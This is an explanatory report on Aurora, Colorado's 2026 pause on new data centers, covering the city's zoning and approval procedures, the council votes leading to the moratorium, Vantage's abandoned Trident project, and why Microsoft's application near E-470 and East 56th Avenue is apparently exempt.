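# The data center pause in Aurora, Colorado, and the Microsoft project that goes ahead despite it

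## Data centers in Aurora and how the city approves them

On 23 November 2026 the city council of Aurora, Colorado, passed a moratorium on new data centers through September 2027, Sentinel Colorado reported in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026). The moratorium temporarily bars the city from accepting, processing or approving data center applications. But it does not stop the application Microsoft filed in October to build a data center near the E-470 toll road and East 56th Avenue, in the northeast of the city. About a week after the vote, Microsoft was going ahead with the project, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026).

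Aurora, which borders Denver on the east, is Colorado's third-largest city, with about 400,000 people. It is still growing eastward over open land toward E-470 and Denver International Airport. (Aurora, Illinois, is a different city, with its own data center moratorium dating from September 2025.) The council has ten members, six elected by ward and four elected citywide, and the mayor, Mike Coffman, breaks ties. In August 2026 the ten members split evenly over an earlier proposal for a data center pause, and Coffman's vote defeated it 6 to 5, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*. A city manager, Jason Batchelor, runs the administration.

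Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026) reports that CBRE Data Center Solutions, part of the real-estate firm CBRE, has cited land and electricity as reasons for developers' interest in Aurora and Colorado Springs. Amy Wiles, who represents a fast-growing part of eastern Aurora on the city council, considers her district ripe for more data centers. City policy also steers business toward the east side. The City of Aurora's *Mixed-Use -- Airport (MU-A)*, a chapter of the zoning code, sets out a district meant to benefit economically from the airport, with employers near the airport, Interstate 70 and E-470. Up to half of the land in a master plan there may allow housing, so homes can end up next to large business sites.

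### What a data center contains

A data center is a room, building or campus full of servers, the computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. Websites, digital payments and streaming have depended on data centers for decades. Wilson (2026) writes in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* that they range from one room in a company's office to millions of square feet. The largest are hyperscale data centers, campuses where large technology companies run AI and cloud services. They take up more land than older data centers and need much more power.

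Aurora's table of land uses has a single entry for data centers, whatever their size. Elsewhere in Colorado, officials have taken size into account. A bill that failed in the state legislature in 2026 would have applied to centers with a peak demand above 30 megawatts. Broomfield, a city northwest of Denver, paused only those that use 10 megawatts or more. In Woodland Park, Wilson reports, a council member warned against wording so broad that it would limit a supermarket's server room.

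Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a data center needs constant cooling. Evaporative cooling removes the heat by evaporating water, which the operator has to keep replacing. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid and needs little new water. But the less water a center needs, the more energy it uses, Michael Grassmick, a vice president at the data center operator QTS, told a town hall meeting in Aurora, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora considers targeted regulations for new data centers amidst growing concerns*. Marshall Brown, who heads the city's water utility, told residents that Aurora's standards already effectively rule out centers that rely heavily on evaporative cooling, Axios reported.

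Most centers also keep diesel generators for power cuts. The generators emit exhaust, and together with the fans and cooling equipment they produce a hum that people can hear hundreds of feet away at some sites. The Colorado Air Quality Control Commission enforces the state's air pollution rules, and Grassmick said that operators must report every use of a generator to it. Aurora regulates noise, with limits that vary by zone and time of day but are the same for data centers as for other businesses. Batchelor said that the city evaluates the noise at a site when someone complains.

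A large data center in Aurora also needs a connection to the grid, which Xcel Energy owns. It may need new transmission equipment as well as its own local distribution system. Hollie Velasquez Horvath of Xcel said that data centers pay for both, and that Xcel owns and operates the transmission equipment. Many people doubt that their own bills will be unaffected. In a Gallup poll that Wilson cites, about 70 percent of Americans opposed data center construction in their town, for reasons that included higher utility bills, exhaust and noise.

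### The data centers already in Aurora

At the town hall, which Sentinel Colorado dates to June 2026, Batchelor counted nine established data centers in Aurora, the oldest from the 1990s, and five more at various stages of the city's development process. The count of five may be out of date, because Microsoft filed its application four months after the town hall, and in November Vantage Data Centers withdrew Trident, a data center it had proposed near homes off 48th Avenue, as The Denver Focal reported in *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026).

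The largest of the nine is the QTS campus at 1160 Gun Club Road, south of the airport. Wilson describes it as the only hyperscale site in Colorado. It can draw up to 160 megawatts continuously, compared with 240 for the EVRAZ steel mill in Pueblo, the state's largest user of electricity. QTS was still building in August 2026, and it plans for its Colorado data centers to draw up to 200 megawatts over the next five years.

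Published figures for the campus differ. Axios reports that it covers 65 acres. The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* gives 80 acres and a planned capacity of over 177 megawatts; it does not name QTS but evidently describes the same site. The power figures may refer to different stages of construction, but the difference in acreage is harder to explain.

### Where the zoning allowed data centers

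Aurora keeps its zoning and subdivision rules in one law, the Unified Development Ordinance, which took effect on 21 September 2019, according to the City of Aurora's *Building & Zoning Code*. The ordinance divides the city into districts, and a table shows which land uses each allows. A "P" means the ordinance permits the use outright, subject to any standards for that use. A "C" marks a conditional use, which needs a public hearing and a case-by-case decision. An empty cell means the district does not allow the use.

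Before the new rules, the table in the City of Aurora's *Use Regulations* permitted data centers outright in five districts and as a conditional use in two. According to Sentinel Colorado, the five were the industrial districts, the airport districts and a mixed-use district that it calls "office-industrial", though the city's own list calls it Mixed-Use Office/Institutional. The two conditional districts were also mixed-use. Residential districts allowed no data centers. For land with "planned development" zoning, the master plan that the city approved with the zoning lists the permitted uses instead.

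Where the table marked data centers "P," for permitted outright, the council had decided to allow them in that district when it adopted the table, and only each project's design remained for review. To change that decision, the council has to amend the ordinance or rezone the land. In either case, the city's planning director makes a recommendation, the Planning and Zoning Commission holds a hearing and makes its own recommendation, and the council holds another hearing and decides.

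### From application to building permit

The City of Aurora's *Zoning and Subdivision Procedures*, which the council amended in April 2025, divide decisions on individual projects mainly between the planning director and the commission. The director administers the ordinance. The commission consists of seven unpaid voters whom the council appoints for three-year terms.

| Step | What it settles | Who decides | Hearing before the commission |
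| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional use (only in "C" districts) | Whether a data center suits this site | Planning and Zoning Commission | Yes |
| Subdivision plat | How the land divides into lots | Planning director | No |
| Site plan that meets the city's standards | Buildings, access and equipment | Planning director | No |
| Site plan with major adjustments | The same, with departures from the standards | Planning and Zoning Commission | Yes |
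| Building permit | Start of construction | City building officials | No |

A developer files one application for all the approvals a project needs except the building permit. The director checks whether the application is complete and has ten days to tell the developer if anything is missing. Review cannot begin until the application is complete. The city notifies the owners of abutting land and registered neighborhood groups within a mile. For some kinds of application, the developer must also hold a neighborhood meeting if a registered group asks for one, if the city receives significant comments or if the director expects controversy. Staff can work on the different approvals at the same time, but none becomes final until the city has granted them all.

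Some projects need a master plan first, for example if the developer will build in phases or the area needs new streets. The commission must decide on the master plan before the city can approve any site plan that depends on it.

The commission may approve a data center as a conditional use only if its size, height, traffic and hours of operation are compatible with the surroundings and it will not change the predominant character of the area. Streets and other public works must have enough capacity for it, and the developer must mitigate harm to the surrounding area as far as practicable. Under the ordinance, the commission makes the decision, and the council reviews it only on appeal or if the council chooses to take it up. Sentinel Colorado, however, reports that the council has the ultimate decision on conditional uses.

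A subdivision plat is the map that legally divides land into lots for building. The director approves it if it meets the subdivision standards and the city's plans, and if existing streets and other infrastructure can serve the development. The city clerk then records it with the county. Microsoft filed a plat in October for land it already owns, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026).

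No data center can get a building permit without a site plan, a detailed drawing of its buildings, access and equipment. If the zoning permits the use outright and the developer asks for no major adjustments, the director alone decides, based on whether the plan complies with the ordinance, other city regulations, and any master plan or earlier conditions that apply to the land. The ordinance includes standards for things like landscaping and building design, but the director does not separately consider whether the project would change the character of the area, as the commission does for a conditional use. If the director finds a case unusually complex or likely to seriously affect the neighborhood, the commission can decide it instead, but it must apply the same criteria.

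A developer who wants major adjustments faces a stricter review, in which the commission holds a hearing and considers, among other things, whether the buildings are compatible with surrounding uses and whether the water and sewer systems have enough capacity.

More projects needed a hearing before the 2025 amendments. Under the earlier rules, found in a 2024 copy of the City of Aurora's *Development Applications*, a large data center in two of the city's three planning subareas had to go before the commission if it was less than 300 feet from a residential district. In the third, Subarea C, which includes land in the Mixed-Use Airport district, the director decided any site plan without a request for major adjustments. The amendments removed the 300-foot rule and extended roughly the Subarea C arrangement to the whole city.

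The building permit comes after the site plan. Before the city issues the permit, the city engineer must approve the construction plans for streets, utilities and other public improvements on the new lots. A site plan normally lapses if the developer does not obtain a permit for the main building within five years.

None of these steps requires a council vote, but the council can take over decisions on conditional uses, plats and site plans. Before such a decision takes effect, any council member may move to call it up, and if the motion passes, the council can approve the project, attach conditions, reverse the decision or send it back to the commission. The applicant or the owner of adjacent property can also appeal to the council within ten days, and must name the rule that the director or the commission got wrong. Far fewer people can appeal than receive notice of an application. A neighborhood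 group half a mile away is notified, for example, but cannot appeal unless it owns adjacent property. On a call-up or an appeal, the council must apply the criteria in the ordinance, so a majority opposed to a data center could refuse it only on grounds found in the existing rules.

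## How the council came to adopt a pause it had rejected

On Monday 10 August 2026 the council considered two resolutions on data centers. Amy Wiles proposed to pause new applications and restrict where data centers could go. Curtis Gardner offered an alternative that included no pause and gave the city manager 35 days to recommend new rules. After what Denver7 describes as two hours of heated discussion, the council defeated Wiles's resolution 6 to 5 and passed Gardner's 7 to 4.

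| | Wiles's resolution (with a pause) | Gardner's resolution (rules only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina, Amy Wiles | For | Against |
| Gianina Horton | For | For |
| Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson | Against | For |
| Mike Coffman (mayor) | Against | For |

Sentinel Colorado names the members who opposed each resolution, so Horton's votes can be inferred by elimination. The eleven votes on Gardner's resolution evidently include Coffman's. Some opponents of Wiles's resolution said they did not want to drive business away. Coffman said he preferred Gardner's because of its timeline of about 30 days for new rules.

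News reports differ on what Wiles's resolution would have done. According to Sentinel Colorado, it would have paused new applications indefinitely, and a separate plan for a six-month moratorium came off the agenda at the start of the meeting. Denver7 reports that Wiles proposed a six-month moratorium on construction. The Center Square reports the same thing in almost the same words, so the two reports may not be independent.

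Sentinel Colorado's version is more likely to be right. It mentions both plans and helps explain the confusion, since residents at the meeting praised the six-month moratorium even though it was no longer up for a vote. The agenda and the text of the resolution would show which version is correct.

### Trident and the mayor's change of course

Seven weeks later, public anger had turned to a single project, Trident. Vantage Data Centers wanted to build it on a 108-acre lot at 23001 East 48th Avenue, in the Windler development in northeast Aurora. Baxtel's industry directory entry, *Vantage*, describes two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet, the first planned for 2028. The lot was larger than the QTS campus, which is less than four miles away.

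It is unconfirmed how far Trident would have been from the nearest homes, and the size of the 108-acre lot does not settle it. If both floors of each building were the same size, the buildings would have covered only about 10 acres, so the distance would have depended on where Vantage placed them.

Residents took their complaints to the council on 28 September, as Harford (2026) reported in *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*. The dispute involved the Green Valley Ranch, The Reserve and Windler neighborhoods. One resident told council members they would retire one day, and added, "I certainly hope you're not betrayed by developers and government officials."

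The measures the council had debated in August offered these residents little. Gardner's rules were to exempt projects already in the city's development process. Even Wiles's pause, as Sentinel Colorado describes it, covered only new applications. If Vantage had applied by August, neither resolution would have stopped Trident. The 35 days for recommending rules had also run out on 14 September, and the council had not yet adopted any.

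On 5 October Coffman changed course. Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (2026) reports that, after the public backlash, he wanted to stop Trident "regardless of the litigation risk" from its developer. The city was still reviewing Trident's site plan that month, according to Baxtel. Coffman's new aim therefore went further than either August resolution, since both dealt with rules for later projects and he now wanted to stop a project with a pending application.

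### Two defeats and a cancelled meeting

On 15 October Coffman called a special meeting of the council to reconsider a moratorium, according to Harford's *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium* (2026). Four days later Coffman cancelled it for lack of support. "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely," Harford's *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (2026) quotes the mayor as saying. Seeking an open-ended pause was a change for Coffman, who in August had chosen the resolution with a short timeline over one with an open-ended pause.

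The shortage of votes is surprising because Mayor Coffman had switched sides. If the five members who voted for Wiles's resolution in August had supported a moratorium in October, he could have broken the tie in its favor. Either at least one of the five was absent or unwilling, or the measure needed more than a simple majority.

Vantage asked the city to hold off on both the moratorium and the new rules while it looked for another site, according to Harford's *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium* (22 October 2026). Delay would have suited Vantage, which still needed approval for a data center somewhere in Aurora. One response quoted in the article opposed any delay and called for rules to ensure "that we never have another Trident situation again". Mayor Coffman took the same position and wanted an indefinite moratorium despite the risk of a lawsuit.

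The council rejected a moratorium again on 26 October, while residents called out "shame". *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'* (Harford, 2026) reports that neighbors cheered when Gary Zimmerman told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us." The vote count is unconfirmed, but the result fits Coffman's warning a week earlier that the moratorium did not have enough votes to pass.

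By 6 November, Mayor Coffman was again pursuing a moratorium, while others called for new rules and an end to tax breaks, according to Harford's *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs* (2026). It was still uncertain whether Vantage would give up the 48th Avenue site. "No decision has been made to relocate the project," Mark Freeman said in the same article.

The next attempt at a pause failed on 9 November, but a ban on tax incentives for data centers advanced at the same meeting (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). At least some members were therefore willing to act against data centers that night without pausing them.

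### The vote of 23 November

Two weeks later, the council considered another moratorium and a rule on relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). The council passed the moratorium on 23 November. Sentinel Colorado quoted Coffman as saying, "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed."

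Coffman is the only person who clearly moved from opposing a pause in August to supporting one. If a simple majority was enough, the moratorium could have passed with the five August supporters and Coffman's tie-breaking vote, without any of the five members who voted against Wiles's resolution (Andrews, Bergan, Gardner, Hancock and Lawson). The vote count and the names on each side still need to be confirmed from the council's minutes, so it is unclear whether any of those five switched, or why.

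Two changes between October and late November may have made the measure easier to support. One was the addition of a time limit. Coffman sought an indefinite moratorium in October, but the one that passed ends in September 2027.

The other change was that Vantage gave up the site. On 18 November Sentinel Colorado still quoted Freeman's statement that there was no decision to relocate. By 24 November Vantage had withdrawn, according to The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026), which cites the television station 9News. If council members knew of the withdrawal before they voted, they had less reason to fear that a moratorium would lead to a lawsuit over Trident. Mayor Coffman's remark that the nightmare was over suggests that they did, but he may have meant the moratorium itself.

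Accounts of why Vantage withdrew also differ. Sentinel Colorado attributes the decision to community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods. The Denver Focal points to pressure over energy use and transparency, but it had no details of the project's location or size, whereas Sentinel Colorado had followed the dispute for two months. Sentinel Colorado's explanation also fits Vantage's search for another site, since moving would put the data center farther from those neighborhoods but would not reduce its electricity use. It is still unclear what Vantage will do with the 108 acres on 48th Avenue, and another developer could take them over.

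## What the pause covers and which projects it exempts

The council voted unanimously for the pause on 23 November, according to Voltgrid News' *Microsoft Aurora Data Center* (2026). Mayor Coffman and five council members had voted against Wiles's resolution in August. Coffman changed sides in October, and on 23 November the other five either voted for the pause or did not vote. Less than a month before that vote, supporters of a moratorium had lacked the seven votes needed just to bring it back to the council.

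The terms may help explain the change, since some opponents in August had worried about driving business away and this version still allows some data centers. Until the council adopts land-use rules, or until 30 September 2027 at the latest, no new data centers may go to the west and south of the point where Powhaton Road meets Interstate 70. It exempts data centers whose development applications the city had already accepted. Voltgrid News takes these terms from Sentinel Colorado's report, not from the ordinance itself.

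### What the city may not do

The ordinance's definition of a data center is unconfirmed, and so is whether it sets a size threshold. If the pause uses the same category as the city's table of land uses, it applies to small server buildings as well as hyperscale campuses. A threshold like Broomfield's 10 megawatts would exempt smaller projects, but it would probably make little difference to the projects residents are fighting, which are all large.

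It is also unconfirmed whether the pause bars the city from accepting applications, processing them, approving them, or all three. A developer could have a site plan ready for approval on the day the pause ends if city staff may still accept and review applications, but would have to wait until then to apply if staff may not accept them. The exemption for applications that the city had "already accepted" suggests that the pause bars the city from accepting new ones.

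### When the pause starts and ends

The pause appears to have taken effect on the night of the vote. The Denver Focal writes that Microsoft applied just before the pause took effect, and the city began reviewing that application hours before the council voted. The effective date in the ordinance would confirm this. If the pause took effect later, other developers had time to apply after the vote.

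The pause can last a little over ten months, counted from 23 November, but it could end much sooner if adopting any new land-use rule is enough to end it. Two weeks after the vote, the council was due to consider one such rule, a setback, which is a minimum distance between data centers and residentially zoned land.

But The Denver Focal reports that the pause was also meant to let the council consider limits on vibration and low-frequency noise. If the pause ended once the setback alone was adopted, developers could apply before those limits existed. The council therefore more likely meant the pause to last until it adopted a full set of rules.

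City officials were still preparing tighter regulations two days after the vote, according to Focal News' *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans* (2026). If the council hasn't adopted new regulations by 30 September 2027, the pause ends and developers can again apply under the old zoning.

It is unconfirmed whether the ordinance has its own procedure for extending the pause. Voltgrid News reports that Hillsboro extended its own data center pause by six months, while the one in Minneapolis lapsed on 21 November.

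### The part of the city left out

The Denver Focal describes the pause as covering "most of the city". Voltgrid News gives the boundary as "west and south" of the intersection of Powhaton Road and I-70. That could mean only the land that is both west of Powhaton Road and south of I-70, or it could mean all land that is either west of the road or south of the highway, which would leave out only the northeastern corner of the city.

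The Vantage and Microsoft sites are both west of Powhaton Road but north of I-70. On the narrower reading, both are outside the boundary, and so are the neighborhoods whose residents campaigned for the pause.

The wider reading is more likely. Voltgrid News reports that Sentinel Colorado listed Trident among the projects that are exempt because the city had already accepted their applications. Trident would not have needed that exemption if its site were outside the boundary. The pause therefore probably leaves out the land north of I-70 and east of Powhaton Road. That land is farther east than Windler and Green Valley Ranch, two of the neighborhoods involved in the dispute over Trident.

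Developers can still apply under the existing rules in that corner of the city, and some districts there don't require a public hearing. The new rules will change this only if the council applies them to the whole city.

### The Trident relocation rule

The boundary may have been intended to give Trident a place to relocate. On 18 November, Sentinel Colorado reported that the council would vote on a moratorium and a rule on relocating Trident, and it listed Powhaton Road among the article's subjects. Vantage had been looking for another site since October. On the day of the vote, it announced that it would no longer pursue the 48th Avenue site and was considering alternatives.

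The text of the relocation rule is unconfirmed, and so is whether the council adopted it. The rule may only have restated that Vantage, like any other developer, can apply for a site outside the boundary. Or it may have been a separate provision, for example one that let Vantage keep its place in the city's review after moving. The difference would matter if Vantage moved to a site inside the boundary. A site plan covers a particular piece of land, so Vantage would need a new application, and the pause would presumably block it without a special provision.

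The council could also have left the northeastern corner out of the pause for reasons unrelated to Vantage. Residents and some council members wanted data centers farther from homes. The Denver Focal reports that Zimmerman, who had campaigned against Trident, said Microsoft's project "belongs further out", and that Wiles hoped the city could find Microsoft a site farther from Windler. Exempting the corner serves that aim by pushing new projects east, whether or not Vantage uses the exemption.

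The pause would not have stopped Trident on 48th Avenue, as Coffman had wanted in October. Vantage itself decided to end the project there. If Vantage has announced the move but not formally withdrawn its application, it might still be able to return to the site under the exemption.

### Existing data centers and earlier applications

The nine data centers that Batchelor counted as established in June can keep operating, because the pause applies to new data centers and existing ones need no new approval to continue. Expansion is less certain. If an operator needs a new site plan to add a building, the city could treat that plan as an application for a new data center.

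Projects that the city has approved are also exempt, because it must have accepted their applications first. Some may still need building permits before construction can start, but nothing in the reported terms suggests that the pause covers those permits.

Whether a pending application is exempt depends on what "accepted" means. An application could count as accepted when the developer files it, when the planning director finds it complete or when the review begins. A developer who filed shortly before the vote might qualify under one meaning but not another. Microsoft probably qualifies under all three, though by a narrow margin if the review must have begun.

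The exemption may also cover only the buildings in the accepted application. Dan Bergander is a member of Join Unite, the nonprofit that residents formed to oppose Trident. The Denver Focal reports that he asked whether Microsoft's building was "just the first building of five". If Microsoft needs a separate site plan for later buildings and files it during the pause, the city could refuse to accept it.

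The city's official reasons for the exemptions are unconfirmed. It probably exempted accepted applications because of vested rights, which legally protect a landowner from rules adopted after a set point in the approval process. Coffman's remarks in October show that the council knew it might face a lawsuit over Trident. Voltgrid News notes that earlier moratorium proposals in Aurora also exempted accepted applications. The city probably exempted the northeastern corner because of its distance from homes and Vantage's search for a site.

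### How the pause affects each project

| Project | Status on 23 November | Does the pause stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QTS campus, Gun Club Road | Operating; more construction under way as of August | No, but it might stop an expansion that needs a new application |
| Microsoft, E-470 and East 56th Avenue | Filed in October; review cycle began that day | No |
| Trident, 48th Avenue | Application accepted; Vantage gave up the site that day | No |
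| Trident, new site | No site announced | Probably, if the site is inside the boundary |
| Aerotropolis Logistics Center | Unconfirmed; site plan at an early stage in September | Only if the site is inside the boundary and the city had not accepted an application |
| Others in development | Unconfirmed | Same as for the Aerotropolis Logistics Center |

The table's entry for Microsoft is based on news reports published after the vote. On 29 November, Voltgrid News wrote that the city had not said whether the company's application was exempt. Two days later, Sentinel Colorado reported that Microsoft was moving forward despite the pause.

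A relocated Trident would need a large site. Voltgrid News, citing the Denver Gazette, reports that Vantage's filings with the city put the project at 1.5 million square feet. Baxtel's directory lists about 860,000. The figure from the filings is probably more reliable, although the two could refer to different versions of the plan.

The Aerotropolis Logistics Center is the hardest of the named projects to classify as covered or exempt. Harford reported in *Aurora considers second massive data center proposal near Aurora Highlands* (2026) that it is a proposal for a second very large data center, near the Aurora Highlands development in the northeast of the city. According to a statement quoted in the article, the site plan is "still in its very early stages" and the layout could change.

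That was on 29 September, eight weeks before the vote. The developer may have filed a complete application in that time, or may only have been discussing a draft with city staff. The site's position relative to Powhaton Road also matters, because if the site is in the corner that the pause leaves out, the project can go ahead even if the developer had filed nothing by 23 November.

The other projects are harder still to identify. Batchelor counted five data centers in the city's development process in June but is not known to have named them. Trident and the Aerotropolis Logistics Center may have been among them, which would leave three. Microsoft filed only in October, so its project was probably not one of the five unless the company had already begun talks with the city. A list of the data center applications the city had accepted by 23 November would show whether the pause has stopped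 any projects, and how many.

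## Microsoft's application near E-470 and East 56th Avenue

Microsoft submitted its application to the city and filed the subdivision plat in October 2026, then revised the application on Friday 20 November. In a letter, the city set Monday 23 November as the start of processing for the review cycle. The council voted for the pause that evening.

Voltgrid News credits these dates to the television station CBS Colorado, which took them from documents on the city's website. The Denver Focal published the same dates on the same day, 29 November, and both outlets feature members of the same residents' group. The Denver Focal was probably rewriting the station's report, so the dates depend on one newsroom's reading of the documents.

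It is unclear whether city staff first began reviewing the application on 23 November. If the October application was incomplete, Microsoft may have supplied the missing parts on 20 November, and staff could begin only after that. But a "review cycle" can also be one of several rounds in which staff comment on the plans and the developer submits corrections. In that case, staff had already reviewed the October version, and the project was further along than a 23 November start would suggest. The city's letter and any staff comments from before 20 November would show which explanation is correct.

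The exact day of the October filing is also unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft applied before or after the council rejected a moratorium on 26 October. The revision came two days after Sentinel Colorado reported that the council would vote on another moratorium. Microsoft may have hurried the revision for that reason, but the project was not a response to the pause, because Microsoft had probably owned the land for more than four years.

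### The land and its zoning

Microsoft bought about 260 acres near Denver International Airport by March 2022, according to CoStar News' *Microsoft's Big Denver Land Deal Is Latest Sign of Tech Industry Push* (2022). According to Baxtel, the land previously belonged to the developer LC Fulenwider and lies directly south of Denali Logistics Park. Fulenwider and the real-estate firm Hines are developing the 420-acre park northeast of E-470 and 60th Avenue.

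The 260 acres are probably the site in Microsoft's 2026 application. Land directly south of the park would extend toward 56th Avenue, where Microsoft has applied to build, and CBS Colorado reported that Microsoft owns the site in the application. However, Baxtel lists the 260 acres only as a planned Microsoft data center and does not connect them with the 2026 filing.

On 9 March 2022, three weeks before CoStar's report, the Planning and Zoning Commission approved an amendment to the Fulenwider master plan, with three adjustments and a condition that the applicant resolve outstanding technical issues. The City of Aurora's *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes* (2022) gives the location as north of 56th Avenue between Picadilly Road and the line of Harvest Road. Both the location and the name fit Microsoft's tract, but only the map in the master plan would confirm that the plan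 covers it.

If it does, Microsoft may not need a new master plan, and the commission would have one fewer decision to make on the project. The site plan would still have to comply with the existing master plan, including any limits on uses or building size.

The zoning of the tract is unconfirmed. Gary Zimmerman, who campaigned against Trident, told The Denver Focal that "the entire area is zoned residential." Microsoft's land probably is not, because Aurora doesn't allow data centers in residential districts and there is no report of Microsoft asking the city to rezone. The adjacent logistics park and the nearby airport and E-470 suggest that the land is in the Mixed-Use Airport district or has planned development zoning with industrial uses.

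The tract's zoning affects who decides on the application. Sentinel Colorado lists the airport districts among those that permitted data centers outright. If the tract is in one of them, Microsoft doesn't need a conditional use approval. If the tract has planned development zoning, whether Microsoft needs one depends on the uses in the master plan.

### One building or a campus

Microsoft has not publicly explained the project. It told CBS Colorado that it would respond to questions but had not done so by publication on 29 November, and it did not reply to The Denver Focal for its reports of 29 November and 7 December. Most of what the public knows about the plans therefore comes from city documents and from residents who oppose them.

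Published figures for the project's size differ. CBS Colorado reported about 385,000 square feet. The Denver Focal gave the same figure on 29 November, but on 7 December it reported 1.5 million square feet, citing plans submitted to the city.

Both figures could be right if the first is for one building and the second for a whole campus. Four buildings of 385,000 square feet would come to 1.54 million. Built on one story, 385,000 square feet would cover about 3 percent of the 260 acres, and 1.5 million would cover about 13 percent. Microsoft has planned a campus of similar size in Rome, Georgia, where Baxtel reports that it filed in October for three buildings with 1,659,000 square feet of floor space on 349 acres.

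But The Denver Focal, or the outlet it was rewriting, more likely confused the project with Trident, which is also listed at 1.5 million square feet in Vantage's filings. The 7 December article discusses both projects. Microsoft's revision of its application is unlikely to explain the increase, because CBS Colorado reported the smaller figure after that revision. The larger figure could be right only if CBS Colorado left out part of the plans or Microsoft filed more of them in the following week.

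The figure of 385,000 square feet is therefore the better one for the application under review, though Microsoft could still expand the campus by applying for more buildings later. The subdivision plat may give an early sign of whether it plans to, because it shows the number and size of the lots Microsoft wants to create. Any later phases marked on the site plan would be stronger evidence.

### Power, cooling and distance from homes

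Neither Microsoft nor the city has published the project's power demand, Voltgrid News reported on 29 November. The campus in Georgia allows a rough estimate. Its planned capacity is 422 megawatts, or about 254 watts per square foot. At the same ratio, the Aurora project would need:

| Floor area | Estimated capacity | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 385,000 square feet | About 98 megawatts | Below the 160 megawatts of the QTS campus |
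| 1.5 million square feet | About 380 megawatts | Above the 240 megawatts of the EVRAZ steel mill |

These estimates could be far off, because data centers differ in how densely operators pack the servers and in how much floor space they use for other things. The dispute over size still matters because, by these estimates, the larger project could need more power than the state's largest electricity user, while the smaller one would need less than a data center that Aurora already has.

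The cooling system is also unconfirmed. In January 2026 Microsoft announced that it planned to use closed-loop cooling at new data centers, according to OPB's *A small town in Central Washington is Microsoft’s answer* (2026). This company-wide plan is not a commitment in the Aurora application, though Aurora's rules also favor closed-loop cooling.

The number of backup generators has not been reported. The site plan should help answer both questions because it has to show equipment as well as buildings. It would also show where Microsoft wants to put the generators and cooling equipment, and so how far their noise would travel to reach homes.

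No outlet is known to have published a measured distance from the building to the nearest home. Zimmerman said that Microsoft is "literally across the street" from land zoned residential, which describes the edge of the property. A square tract of 260 acres would be more than 3,300 feet on each side, so the building could be anywhere from little more than the width of the street to over half a mile from the residential land.

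Zoned land and existing homes may also be at different distances, because developers are still building in this part of Aurora and some of the land across the street may be empty. Council member Amy Wiles spoke of the project's "Windler neighbors", which suggests that she meant homes in the development where Vantage wanted to build Trident.

### What "moving forward" meant in early December

Sentinel Colorado reported on 1 December that Microsoft was moving forward with the data center. City staff were then eight days into the review cycle, and there is no report that the city had approved anything. The report therefore meant that Microsoft had kept its application under review, not that it had started construction.

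Microsoft still needs the city to approve the plat and the site plan. The planning director decides both if the zoning permits data centers outright and Microsoft asks for no major adjustments to the city's standards. Neither decision requires a public hearing. The city's table of approvals, as copied in Zoneomics' *5 Zoning and Subdivision Procedures*, marks plats and site plans the same way, apparently to show a decision without a hearing, followed by a possible appeal or call-up. For conditional uses, it shows a review and then a decision in angle brackets, which evidently stand for a hearing.

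The commission would have to hold a hearing if Microsoft needs a conditional use approval, a change to the master plan or major adjustments. The director could also send the site plan to the commission, and the dispute over Trident is an obvious reason to consider doing so. Residents would then get a hearing, but the city would have no new grounds to refuse the site plan.

Residents could also get a hearing after the director decides, through an appeal or a council call-up. Zoneomics' copy marks both with angle brackets too, so the council probably holds a hearing when it takes up a case. A call-up needs a majority of the council. An appeal does not, but the owner of the residential land across the street could bring one only if the city treats land on the other side of a street as adjacent.

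The city may also require Microsoft to hold a neighborhood meeting before any decision. Join Unite, the residents' group that opposed Trident, could ask for one if the city has registered it as a neighborhood group. Its members told CBS Colorado that they learned of the application only days after the vote. The city may not have sent notices by then, or Join Unite may not have been on the notification list.

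After the site plan, Microsoft needs the city engineer's approval of its construction plans and then a building permit, neither of which requires a hearing. It also needs a grid connection from Xcel Energy. The status of that request is unconfirmed. The connection could take longer than the city's review if Xcel has to build new transmission equipment.

### Which new rules would bind the project

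The council has dealt with rules for data centers one at a time since August, so which rules apply to Microsoft's project depends partly on whether each came before or after the company's October filing.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it bind Microsoft's current application? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing noise limits and standards for large water users | In force before Microsoft applied | Yes |
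| Ban on evaporative cooling | Council approved it in September | Probably |
| Pause | Council passed it on 23 November | No, because of the exemption for accepted applications |
| Setback from residentially zoned land | Before the council on 7 December | Probably not |
| Limits on vibration and low-frequency noise | Under consideration | Depends on how the council writes them |
| Ban on tax incentives | Pending | Yes, for incentives the city has not yet granted |

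The ban on evaporative cooling and the setback both originated in Curtis Gardner's resolution of 10 August. According to Sentinel Colorado, the resolution applied only to future data centers and also called for setbacks and landscape buffers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. In mid-September the council approved the ban but remained divided over the setbacks, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026).

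Microsoft applied after the September vote, so its project should count as a future data center under the ban. It might not if the vote was preliminary and the ban took effect only later, or if the city considers the project to have entered the development process before October, for example through early talks with staff. This may make little practical difference, given the city's existing water standards and Microsoft's plan to use closed-loop systems.

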